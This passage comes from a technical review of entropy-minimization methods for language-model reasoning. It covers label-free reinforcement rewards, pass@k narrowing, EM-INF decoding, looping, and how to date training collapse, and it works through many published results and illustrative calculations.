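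The first conclusion fits the earlier evidence of changes shared across problems, since sharpening the answers to each problem separately could not raise accuracy above that of the initial vote. The second conclusion requires a comparison with the untrained model's pass@k, which depends on the test. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model has a pass@64 of 60.0% on AIME 2024 and 92.5% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. He and colleagues label their results AIME 2024, in which case 68.1% would exceed the untrained model's pass@64. But their untrained model scores 33.2% with a vote over two responses, which is no more accurate than a single response. That score is close to the 30.0% that *Revisiting Entropy* reports on AMC and far from the 10.0% it reports on AIME. The results therefore probably come from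 an AMC test, and the trained model may be solving only problems that the untrained model could already solve within 64 attempts.

### What researchers have measured

Zhou and colleagues also compared several label-free methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same settings and 500 training questions from MATH-500. One method, the semantic-entropy reward, scores each rollout by the share of its group whose answers mean the same as its own. Another, their own method, adds a reward for unusual reasoning to a majority vote. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16, in percent.

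| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 / 89.6 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| Majority vote | 79.3 / 83.2 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 79.9 / 88.9 | 11.8 / 31.6 | 9.5 / 26.3 |
| Majority vote plus novelty | 79.8 / 93.8 | 19.0 / 43.2 | 16.1 / 41.9 |

With the majority vote, the model's pass@16 on MATH-500 fell by 6.4 points, the equivalent of 32 problems, while its pass@1 rose by 12 points. The semantic-entropy reward lowered pass@16 much less. Its largest drop, on AIME 2025, was about one problem in 30, so this comparison is only weak evidence that lowering semantic entropy reduces pass@16. The rewards also differ when the vote is close. If eight rollouts split evenly between two answers, the semantic-entropy reward is the same for all of them and doesn't push the model toward either answer, whereas a majority vote picks one answer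 and counts the other as wrong.

Under the novelty reward, rollouts that agree with the majority earn between 0.5 and 1, and those that disagree earn between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, more unusual reasoning earns a higher reward. The method also includes a bonus for high token entropy and a looser limit on how much an update can raise the probability of a rare token. When Zhou and colleagues removed the novelty reward and kept the other two parts, pass@16 on AIME 2024 fell from 43.2% to 27.0%, below the untrained model. Keeping the next-token distributions spread out was therefore not enough in that run to preserve a variety of solutions. The effect was smaller when they trained on AIME 2024 itself, where removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 from 40.9% to 35.6%.

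Some of their largest losses are on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where majority-vote training on AIME 2024 reduced the smaller model's pass@16 from 85.6% to 73.5%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. A high pass@16 on this test is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and the decline mainly measures how much less the model's guesses vary.

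The best evidence for the certainty rewards themselves comes from the programming experiments of Jin and colleagues. Under the probability-disparity reward, pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105. Over the same steps, the GRPO model's majority-vote accuracy with 32 samples rose from 76.7% to 80.0%.

The fall from 76.7% to 60.0% means that the model solved 18 of the 30 problems instead of 23. A problem that the model solves on 2% of attempts has a 48% chance of being solved at least once in 32 attempts, so some problems will switch between solved and unsolved by chance. If ten of the 30 had near-even odds like these, two evaluations of an unchanged model would typically differ by about two problems. A loss of five is probably more than noise, but it comes from one run with one reward, and its size is uncertain.

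On LiveCodeBench v5, the pattern at step 80 is different, here with a limit of about 16,000 tokens:

| Training reward | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs (GRPO) | 17.9 | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| Trajectory entropy | 14.7 | 23.0 | 26.9 |
| Token entropy | 14.0 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

These were the better certainty rewards at that step. Models trained with them trail GRPO by 3 to 4 points with one attempt and by about 4 with eight. They gain proportionally at least as much from extra attempts, since pass@8 is 1.8 to 1.9 times pass@1 for the entropy rewards and 1.7 times for GRPO. At this stage, the models seem to have become less accurate overall rather than to have lost variety. When Jin and colleagues instead trained on the LiveCodeBench problems themselves, the trajectory-entropy model reached about 80% pass@32 on AIME 2024 at step 50 and declined afterwards, so some useful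 variety can survive the early steps.

No study appears to have plotted pass@k at 64 to 1,024 attempts for a model trained by entropy minimization alongside its untrained version. The largest k in the comparisons above is 32 for certainty rewards and 16 for semantic entropy. He and colleagues calculated pass@256 for untrained models, as a possible predictor of how well reinforcement learning would work on them. Small values of k can't distinguish an answer that has become rare from one that has practically disappeared. In the two-problem example, 1,024 attempts would still solve the hard problem 64% of the time after training, but would almost never solve it if the success rate per attempt were one in a million.

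### Narrowing under correct-answer rewards

Training with correct answers can also narrow a model's responses. Yue and colleagues raise a related question in their 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* If the trained model does better at pass@1 but the base model does better at large k, the training may only have made it easier to sample solutions the base model could already produce.

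Some results fit that description. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2024, pass@32 was 48.0% for the base model and 47.0% after training. On AIME 2025, the base model needed 256 attempts to reach 50%, and the GRPO model was still below 50% at that point. Adding an entropy bonus whose weight adapted during training avoided the loss, with a pass@32 of 63.2% and a pass@256 of 72.4% on AIME 2024.

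The loss can also be temporary. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tracked GURU-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, visual puzzles and programming. For the first 160 steps, pass@1 rose while entropy and pass@k at the largest k fell sharply. Entropy then levelled off, and pass@1 and pass@k at large k both improved slowly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compares models at up to 256 attempts and reports that choosing training problems near the edge of a model's ability often improves results at both small and large k, while ordinary training with correct answers was less reliable at 256 attempts.

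*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that ordinary GRPO raised average pass@64 over five mathematics benchmarks from 68.4% to 74.4%, and single-attempt accuracy from 20.4% to 44.1%. But pass@64 fell from 80.5% to 72.9% on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions that had no counterpart in the training data. The paper also measured variety by how many different word sequences the responses contained. Over training, this measure had an average correlation of 0.87 with entropy across four runs, and rewarding low entropy made the responses even less varied.

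The two kinds of training differ in how they respond to a wrong answer that the model strongly prefers. Suppose seven of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer. A majority-vote reward gives the right rollout a large negative score, as in the earlier example, while a correct-answer reward gives it an equally large positive score. Under an entropy reward, the right rollout will probably score below the others if it is rare because its reasoning is unusual and uncertain.

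Now suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, which happens about two thirds of the time when the success rate is 0.05. Under a correct-answer reward, every score is zero, so the group neither helps the model find the right answer nor directly strengthens a wrong one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore attributes the loss of hard problems under correct-answer training to missing evidence. The model rarely samples a right answer to such a problem, while updates from other problems sharpen its responses through the shared weights. An entropy reward also does direct harm, because its scores differ even when every rollout is wrong. Training then reinforces the most confident error and takes probability from the alternatives, including the right answer.

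Another experiment in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* shows how much penalties matter. The researchers rewarded correct answers and trained one model only on tokens with positive or zero scores and another only on tokens with negative or zero scores. Single-attempt accuracy on mathematics was nearly equal, at 42.3% and 42.7%. Average pass@64 was 67.7% for the model trained without penalties, slightly below the untrained model's 68.4%, and 73.5% for the penalty-only model. Final entropy was 0.015 nats without penalties and 0.88 nats with only penalties. On programming, however, the penalty-only model had the lower pass@64, at 26.5% against 33.5%.

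Entropy rewards also produce negative scores, but they give them to uncertain rollouts instead of wrong ones. Lowering the probability of a common response spreads the distribution out, but a trajectory-entropy reward is most likely to penalize unusual responses, which concentrates it further. Missing labels aren't the whole problem, though, since the novelty method of Zhou and colleagues raised pass@16 without using any correct answers as labels.

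### Raising the sampling temperature

Sampling at a higher temperature is one way to get more varied responses from a sharpened model. Gao and colleagues tested this on models trained by one-shot entropy minimization, repeating the training with 16 random seeds. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell steadily as the evaluation temperature rose, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning with correct answers often became more accurate.

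Gao and colleagues suggest that entropy minimization raises the probability of tokens that were already most likely, so always choosing the top token works well and sampling less likely tokens does harm. They think reinforcement learning with correct answers also raises useful tokens that used to be very unlikely. These often end up in the middle of the ranking, where a higher temperature makes the model choose them more often. As evidence, they report that the logits became more skewed towards high values after entropy minimization and less skewed after reinforcement learning. They didn't check whether the tokens that moved up led to right answers.

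The models in this experiment had trained for only about ten steps, so the sensitivity to temperature appears while accuracy is still near its peak. Extra variety at that stage lowers accuracy on each attempt, but it could still raise the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. If a higher temperature cut the success rate on the easy problem from 0.95 to 0.80 and restored the hard one from 0.001 to 0.02, average pass@1 would fall from 0.48 to 0.41 while pass@64 would rise from 0.53 to 0.86. Gao and colleagues report only average accuracy. They use the term "pass@k" when describing how they chose the training question, but their formula gives the share of k responses that are correct.

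## Lowering entropy at decoding time

EM-INF lowers entropy during decoding and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any damage is limited to the response being generated. The response can degrade because each token EM-INF influences becomes part of the context for the next one.

### The procedure at one position

At each position, the model computes its logits as usual. EM-INF then treats these logits as free variables and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the loss

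L = max(H(softmax(z)), δ),

where z is the list of logits and δ is a minimum entropy, or floor. While the entropy is above δ, each step lowers it. Once it falls below δ, the loss is constant, so the gradient is zero and the logits stop changing. The program samples a token from the adjusted distribution and discards the adjustment before moving on to the next position.

Agarwal and colleagues report that entropy floors between 0.1 and 0.5 nats work best and that 5 to 15 gradient steps are enough. In a choice between two tokens, floors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 correspond to probabilities of about 0.80, 0.91 and 0.98 for the leading token. EM-INF doesn't change positions where the entropy is already below the floor.

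If the steps are small, the entropy may never reach the floor. The earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90. Ten steps of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 raise the top probability to about 0.69 and lower the entropy only to about 0.80. At the same learning rate, Adam would move each logit by roughly 0.1 per step regardless of the gradient's size, so ten steps would raise the top probability to about 0.92 and lower the entropy to about 0.33. Agarwal and colleagues describe the update as gradient descent but give no learning rate, so it's unclear how much their version sharpens a typical distribution.

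They also tested a simpler method called adaptive temperature, which sharpens the distribution by dividing every logit by a temperature τ below 1. The program searches for the largest τ that reduces the entropy to max(αH, δ), where H is the original entropy and α is between 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 0.5, τ is about 0.38 in the three-token example, which halves the entropy and raises the top probability to 0.85.

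### Why the limit is greedy decoding

By the gradient formula derived earlier, each step adds η p(log p + H) to a token's logit, where η is the learning rate. This amount is largest for the most likely token, so that token remains the most likely after any number of steps. Without a floor, and barring exact ties, it would eventually receive all the probability, and EM-INF would choose the same tokens as greedy decoding.

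Taking EM-INF to zero entropy is much less harmful than prolonged training. When He and colleagues kept training on the same responses, accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. EM-INF at zero entropy only produces the original model's greedy responses, which for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 40.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.1.

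Temperature scaling has the same limit but takes a different path to it. The table compares the two methods at the same entropy.

| Distribution | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ten gradient steps (η = 0.1) | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Temperature of 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

The gradient steps reduce B's probability more than temperature scaling does and C's less, because the factor p makes the gradient small for unlikely tokens. The difference is greater for very unlikely tokens. A token that starts 600 times less likely than A becomes about 780 times less likely after the gradient steps, but about 4,600 times less likely after temperature scaling. EM-INF therefore does less than temperature scaling to prevent the model from sampling very unlikely tokens.

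Temperature scaling always keeps the tokens in the same order. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a gradient step can reorder tokens below the top one, and they suggest that this gives EM-INF an advantage on difficult problems, where entropy is high. But their proof allows arbitrarily large steps. The update p(log p + H) has a slope of p(log p + H + 1) with respect to log p, and this slope is never below −e^−(H+2). A plain gradient step can therefore swap two tokens only if the learning rate is greater than e^(H+2), which is about 7.4 at zero entropy and 55 at 2 nats. Reordering is thus harder when the model is uncertain, and it is unlikely to explain the results unless the implementation used very large steps or an optimizer that rescales them.

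Lowering the entropy at every position doesn't necessarily make the whole response more predictable. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows this for temperature scaling with a toy model whose only tokens are 0 and 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the next token is again nearly a coin flip, but after a 0 it is 99% certain. The two-token sequence has an entropy of 1.074 nats at a temperature of 1 and 1.058 at 1/3, but 1.077 at 1/10. The lower temperature makes the first token more likely to be 1, which leads to the less predictable continuation. EM-INF could have the same effect, since it also sharpens the distribution at each position without accounting for later ones.

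### Results and cost

On SciCode, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved three full problems unmodified, seven with EM-INF, and five with adaptive temperature. On the 288 subproblems that make up the full ones, adaptive temperature did best, with 28.8% against 27.1% for EM-INF and 25.4% for the unmodified model. The subproblem comparison is more reliable because it covers more items, and there EM-INF gained only about five subproblems. EM-INF raised the 7-billion-parameter version's subproblem score from 11.5% to 16.7%, but that model solved one full problem with EM-INF and two with greedy decoding.

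Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) got weaker results from EM-INF when they ran it as a baseline for their own decoding method in *Spectral Logit Sculpting*. They ran EM-INF with 10 steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and a floor of 0.3. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the physics test has 372 questions on semiconductors.

| Model and test | Original study, unmodified | Original study, EM-INF | Re-run, unmodified | Re-run, EM-INF |
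|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 40.5 | 42.0 | 40.5 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LeetCode | 47.2 | 51.7 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, physics | 23.4 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 44.2 | 46.4 | 43.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, physics | 18.6 | 23.1 | 19.1 | 17.5 |

Only the LeetCode gain clearly reappears in the re-run. Li and colleagues had little incentive to tune a competing method, and if they used plain gradient descent, their settings would hardly have sharpened the distributions. The original gains could also be partly noise. On the AMC competition test, the same unmodified model solved 34 of 83 problems in one study and 39 in the other. That five-problem difference is larger than EM-INF's four-problem gain in the original study.

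The original study also sampled at a temperature of 0.1 by default in these tests. At that temperature, the sampler picks a token with half the leading token's probability about once in a thousand draws. The unmodified model was already close to greedy decoding, so further sharpening could change the output mainly where two tokens were nearly tied.

The stronger argument for EM-INF is that it needs less computation than its main competitor, self-consistency. Self-consistency takes a majority vote over several responses, so its computation grows with the number of samples. EM-INF needs only one response, and adjusting the logits takes little computation compared with running the model. On AMC, Agarwal and colleagues found that EM-INF matched four-sample self-consistency with about a third of the computation. When they combined the two methods, EM-INF helped less as the number of samples grew,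 which they attribute to less varied responses.

Neither group reports how accuracy changes as the floor falls or the number of steps increases. Evidence from related methods conflicts on whether a floor is useful. Li and colleagues' method sharpens logits along patterns found in recent positions, but only where the entropy is above 0.5. Removing this threshold lowered the average mathematics score from 42.7% to 40.2% and the physics score from 24.2% to 20.7%. *ReSET* (2026) found nearly the opposite in reasoning models compressed to a 4-bit number format. Lowering the temperature at confident positions consistently improved accuracy, while changing it at uncertain positions helped little, except when it was raised moderately. This result may not apply to uncompressed models, because compression may add noise to confident positions that sharpening then removes.

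### Errors and loops within one response

Under EM-INF, damage can't build up from one question to the next, except in a conversation where earlier responses remain in the context.

Sharpening can commit the model to an error early in a response. Suppose the model starts a solution with a wrong step 55% of the time and the right one 45% of the time. If EM-INF lowers the entropy to a floor of 0.3, the model starts with the wrong step about 91% of the time. Every later token is then conditioned on that step, and, as in training, sharpening can also suppress words such as "wait" that might lead to a correction.

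Lowering the sampling temperature can make reasoning models loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems, sampling 20 responses at each temperature. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, and looping became less common as the temperature rose. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

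Difficult problems made loops more likely. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hardest AIME problems and 13% of responses to the easiest. Overall, it looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose responses it had learned from, looped in only 4%. In one case, the small model kept repeating how to sort the letters of a two-letter word. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the text leading up to the loop, it made progress even with greedy decoding, so the context alone hadn't made the loop unavoidable.

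To find out why models loop, Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on walks through a graph with five branches. At the junction, the training walks took the correct branch 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that hasn't learned which branch is correct will divide the 70% evenly among the five, giving each a probability of 0.14. Returning to the start is then the most likely single move, even though the branches have a combined probability of 0.7. With greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

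Entropy minimization makes the return to the start more likely in such a case. Halving the temperature raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.48, and halving it again raises it to 0.81. In a language model, returning to the start might correspond to restating a known fact, while the probability of the correct next step is spread over several alternatives that the model can't tell apart.

Even a little randomness can prevent a loop. In another version of the graph task, the training walks took each branch equally often and returned to the start after each wrong one. The model learned these walks almost perfectly but consistently gave certain branches slightly higher probability. Greedy decoding kept returning to those branches and succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with about 99% at the higher temperatures tested. The floor in EM-INF could offer similar protection. If a model chooses between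 repeating a passage and moving on, a floor of 0.5 leaves about a 20% chance of moving on each time, while a floor of 0.1 leaves only 2%.

Because repetition reinforces itself, the entropy falls below the floor once a loop is well under way, and EM-INF no longer changes the logits. EM-INF can therefore help start a loop, but it doesn't strengthen an established one or help the model escape. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) proposes a correction that estimates the entropy of the text that would follow each possible token, then reduces the probability of tokens likely to lead to either predictable repetition or nonsense. The exact version is impractical because it runs the model once for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

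No study appears to have counted loops under EM-INF, or measured its effect on calibration or on pass@k with many attempts. The published accuracy tests were also unlikely to reveal loops. They used instruction-tuned models, several of which Pipis and colleagues found to loop very little. In the re-run by Li and colleagues, responses averaged only about 600 tokens on MATH-500. A much better test would be to run EM-INF with several floors on a small reasoning model, using long responses to hard problems.

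### Selecting whole reasoning steps

The closest evidence of too much entropy minimization at decoding time comes from *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*. Its method samples several candidates for the next reasoning step, usually a short paragraph, and keeps the one with the highest average self-certainty. It repeats this until the model answers or has written 40 steps. With two to eight candidates per step, the method matched or beat greedy decoding on MATH-500 for small Qwen and Llama models.

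The researchers then sampled 16 candidates per step with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 MATH-500 problems, and varied how many steps used this selection. Accuracy was highest when they applied it only to the first one to five steps, and lower when they applied it throughout the response. They interpret this as over-optimization, in which repeated selection for confidence leads to brittle or degenerate reasoning.

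Selecting among whole steps can change a response more than EM-INF can, because it can favor text that the model would rarely write. If 5% of candidates are confident but useless repetitions, a set of 16 will include at least one 56% of the time, and the selection may choose it for its high self-certainty. With 40 rounds of selection, even a much rarer bad step would have many chances to enter the response. The results come from a small experiment and don't include how much text the responses repeated, so confident errors without repetition could also explain the drop in accuracy.

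## How soon collapse arrives under each variant

Measured in training steps, the earliest recorded decline occurs under the token-level loss, starting at about step 10. Under the certainty rewards, the recorded accuracy peaks come at step 20 or later. However, these figures come from studies with different models, data, learning rates and definitions of collapse.

### Criteria for collapse

Accuracy usually gives the earliest date for collapse. A run has passed its peak once its test accuracy falls from its highest value and doesn't return to it. Researchers need correct answers to apply this criterion, and they can only apply it afterwards. Noise can also shift the date. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy with four responses to each of 279 LiveCodeBench problems, so at an accuracy near 16%, sampling error alone can reach about 1.1 percentage points. If the true accuracy stayed level for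 50 steps, the highest measurement could fall at any of them.

Collapse can also be defined as response length falling below a threshold, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. In the self-certainty run of Jin and colleagues, the average response shrank from 7,349 tokens to under 1,000 by step 90. The threshold is arbitrary, though, and this criterion misses a model that collapses by repeating itself up to the token limit.

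*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* defines a "Model Collapse Step" for training with the majority-vote reward as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that receive the same reward from the majority vote as they would from the correct answer. The table gives a worked example for a question with eight rollouts.

| Final answers | Rollouts with the same reward | Reward accuracy |
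|---|---|---|
| All eight right | 8 | 100% |
| Three share a wrong answer, five give different wrong answers | 5 | 62.5% |
| Five share a wrong answer, one is right, two give other wrong answers | 2 | 25% |
| Five share a wrong answer, three are right | 0 | 0% |
| All eight share a wrong answer | 0 | 0% |

A model can get every answer wrong and still have a reward accuracy above 60%, because scattered wrong answers that lose the vote correctly receive no reward, but a right answer that loses the vote counts as an error. Reward accuracy therefore drops below 1% only when the vote is wrong on nearly every question and hardly any rollouts give other wrong answers. A model that began with many correct votes reaches this point late in its collapse.

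He et al. compare starting models by the training step at which each one collapses. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. The training requires no correct answers, but the measurement does, because their formula for reward accuracy compares each reward with the correct one. They nevertheless describe the test as needing no correct answers.

These criteria can place collapse at very different steps in the same run. With the token-entropy reward, Jin and colleagues' programming model was most accurate at step 30. Its responses had shrunk by more than 85% by step 100 but were probably back near the token limit by step 160, so by a length threshold it would seem to have recovered. It still solved more than 13% of the test problems at that point. Reward accuracy doesn't apply directly to a continuous reward, but under a comparably strict criterion,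 such as almost no right answers, this model would count as never having collapsed.

Dating collapse from when accuracy falls below its starting value would give yet another answer. In the self-certainty run on Qwen2.5-3B described earlier, accuracy peaked at step 20, was back near its starting value at step 40, and was seven points lower at step 80. The comparison below uses the peak where a study reports it, because further training starts to do harm at that point.

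### The token-level loss

The clearest curve for a token-level loss comes from one-shot training. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sail problem with a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. They ran the training with 16 random seeds and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks. The average score peaked at about step 10, when the loss was already low, and then declined as the loss continued to fall.

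They call this overconfidence, and argue that the loss does most of its useful reshaping of the distribution within those few steps. How much damage follows is less clear, because they call the decline slight in one passage, warn of significant deviations in the outputs in another, and give no figure for the drop in accuracy. Their experiment shows when the decline starts, but not that a token-level loss eventually ruins the model.

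The step at which scores peak also comes from an average over runs that varied a great deal. With identical settings, one seed's average score could be twice another's. Gao and colleagues don't report how much the timing of the peak varied, and an average can peak at a step where no single run does. Suppose one run scores 50, 45 and 35 at steps 5, 10 and 15, while another scores 38, 47 and 50. Their average is 44, 46 and 42.5, which peaks at step 10, although the runs themselves peak at steps 5 and 15.

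Gao and colleagues also compared learning rates, and 2 × 10⁻⁵ gave the best results. They suggest that a much higher rate makes the model overconfident too quickly, while a lower one slows the improvement. But they compared the models only at step 10. If halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps to the peak, a model trained at 10⁻⁵ would peak at step 20, and one trained at 4 × 10⁻⁵ would peak at step 5. Both would look worse at step 10 even if all three had equally high peaks. Full curves for each learning rate would be needed to tell whether the rate changes how high the peak is or only when it occurs.

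Agarwal and colleagues trained the same model with EM-FT on many questions instead of one. They stopped after 40 steps of 512 responses each, or about 20,500 responses in total, which is less than one pass through their 35,000 mathematics questions. They report a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for their reinforcement learning runs and appear to have used the same rate for EM-FT.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning" reports no decline under EM-FT, but it doesn't show what happened after step 40. Early stopping on validation accuracy usually means that accuracy had stopped improving, so the peak may have been at or shortly before that step. The paper also claims that both EM-FT and EM-RL converge, unlike training that raises entropy, which earlier work found to collapse. The runs were too short to rule out a later decline.

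### Sequence-level rewards

The most precise timings for certainty rewards come from the programming runs of Jin and colleagues, which used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 64 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. LiveCodeBench accuracy peaked at 16.6% at step 30 with the token-entropy reward and at 15.1% at step 50 with the trajectory-entropy reward. With the self-certainty reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200, but the main results don't include the step at which it peaked.

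The fall to 9.3% is far too large to be noise, but the difference between steps 30 and 50 is less certain. The two peak scores are only 1.5 points apart, and each is the highest of several noisy measurements, so repeating both runs could easily reverse their order. The trend is clearer than the exact timing, since all four certainty rewards levelled off or declined while GRPO with test cases continued to improve.

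The comparison of five rewards by He and colleagues covered one pass through the mathematics data, or about 250 steps. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting declined most slowly and did not collapse within that pass. Those trained with the product of token probabilities or either of the two entropy rewards deteriorated sooner. Each reward had its own tuned settings, so the order might differ if all five used the same settings.

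In the programming runs, by contrast, the decline was most severe under self-certainty. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* reports that validation accuracy fell to zero for two models trained with this reward. The reward formula alone is therefore not enough to predict how long a run will last.

Models trained with majority voting have been among the last to degrade. In the experiment by Shafayat et al., accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps. He et al. combined all the settings they had found to stabilize training and still saw collapse at around step 1,000, after roughly four passes through the data. Because the first figure marks peak accuracy and the second marks collapse, they don't show that one run lasted twice as long as the other.

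Agarwal and colleagues stopped EM-RL at step 100, again using validation accuracy. They report the same step for GRPO and RLOO trained with correct answers. Methods with such different rewards are unlikely to peak at exactly the same step, so step 100 may be a common limit or a typical stopping point. It is weak evidence of when EM-RL peaks, and it doesn't indicate when the method collapses.

### Decoding time

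EM-INF has no training steps, so the closest equivalent to the step at which collapse begins is the position in a response where the text starts to go wrong. The number of gradient steps at each position is a less useful measure, because even an unlimited number would only produce the model's greedy output.

The number of positions that EM-INF adjusts should therefore matter more. Suppose it adjusts one position in ten, and each adjustment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a loop or locking in an error that the model would otherwise have avoided. A 600-token response has 60 adjusted positions and a 6% chance of at least one such failure. An 8,000-token response has 800 adjusted positions and a 55% chance. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows how tests with short answers could miss a problem that is common in long ones.

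Agarwal and colleagues don't report accuracy or repetition by position. They describe one programming task in which a model had to build a symmetric matrix and apply random noise to every element. The original model didn't apply noise to the diagonal. With EM-INF, the code was correct and more concise, and it omitted some comments. The shorter text was an improvement in this case, so a fall in length alone would not indicate collapse under EM-INF.

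### Whether the token-level loss is faster

A token-level loss could plausibly act faster than a reward because it gives a direct gradient at every position. A reward gives only one number for an entire response, so the direction of improvement has to be estimated by comparing samples. The one-shot loss peaks at step 10 and the token-entropy reward at step 30, which seems to support this.

Step counts are not directly comparable, however, because a step can contain any number of responses and weight updates, and the learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. Jin and colleagues split each batch of 64 questions into two mini-batches, so every step contained two updates. The table compares the two peaks on four scales, assuming that the one-shot run sampled 64 new responses and made one update in each step.

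| Amount of training at the peak | Token-level loss, one question | Token-entropy reward, programming | Earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 30 | Token-level loss |
| Weight updates | 10 | 60 | Token-level loss |
| Sampled responses | 640 | 30,720 | Token-level loss |
| Learning rate × updates | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Token-entropy reward |

The last row reverses the order. By this measure, the one-shot run had received more than three times as much training as the programming run when it peaked. The trajectory-entropy reward peaked at step 50, which gives a figure of 10⁻⁴, also below that of the token-level loss.

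If both runs used Adam, the product of learning rate and number of updates is an approximate upper limit on how far a weight can move. Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, so a single update usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. A weight gets close to the limit if successive gradients point the same way, but moves much less if they partly cancel. Gradients from one repeated question are probably more consistent than those from noisy rewards on different questions, so the difference in movement may be larger than the table suggests.

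Counting updates also matters when comparing runs within a single study. With the majority-vote reward, He and colleagues found that a mini-batch size of 1 caused collapse within 20 steps, while the most stable settings lasted for about 1,000. Their default batch has 64 questions, so 20 steps with a mini-batch size of 1 contain 1,280 updates. Training with one update per step takes 1,000 steps to make 1,000 updates, so the fiftyfold difference in steps almost disappears when measured in updates.

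The match may be partly a coincidence, because the longer run also had other stabilizing settings. He et al. instead attribute the rapid collapse to stale rewards. Later mini-batches within a step use rewards from an older version of the model, which become less appropriate as the weights change. The number of updates and the staleness could both contribute, since a smaller mini-batch increases both.

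Even the reported steps can be uncertain. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems, response length collapsed around step 70, which they describe as slower than in the main experiment. They say they used the default settings and made three passes through the data. With 64 questions per step, three passes would take only about 13 steps, yet they report results up to step 136. The batch must have been smaller or the number of passes larger, so the steps at which the two runs collapsed can't be compared directly.

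Agarwal and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by training one model with both variants, using the same questions and batch size and apparently the same learning rate. EM-FT stopped after 40 steps and EM-RL after 100, which would suggest that the token-level loss acts faster. But EM-RL sampled four responses per question instead of one, and it had a small KL penalty. EM-RL, GRPO and RLOO also all ran for 100 steps, so step 100 is not a reliable estimate of when EM-RL peaked.

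The learning rates explain why these results don't contradict the one-shot curve. At one update per step, 40 steps of EM-FT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ give a product of learning rate and updates of 4 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the value at which the one-shot run peaked. Agarwal and colleagues may have stopped well before overconfidence would become harmful. Or training on many questions may bring the peak forward, and then the product isn't a reliable guide either.

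It is unclear which training variant collapses sooner. Agarwal and colleagues ran both on the same model, but neither run reached collapse. Gao and colleagues trained past the peak only with a token-level loss, while Jin and colleagues and He and colleagues did so only with sequence-level rewards. Their models range from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and their training questions range from a single physics problem to thousands of problems in mathematics or programming. Any of these differences could account for a threefold gap in when the peak occurs.

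### Measuring drift instead of steps

A better comparison would measure how much the model has changed, for example by the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. Researchers could sample responses from the trained model, compute the log-probability of each token under both models, and average the differences. Plotting accuracy against this average would remove the learning rate and the number of updates from the horizontal axis.

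An experiment by He and colleagues supports this choice. They trained models with the majority-vote reward on question sets of different sizes, each for 600 steps with 32 questions per step. The model trained on 32 questions kept its accuracy, while the one trained on 512 collapsed. Both runs had the same number of steps and updates, but they differed in KL divergence, which reached 0.057 with the smaller set and about twice that with the larger one.

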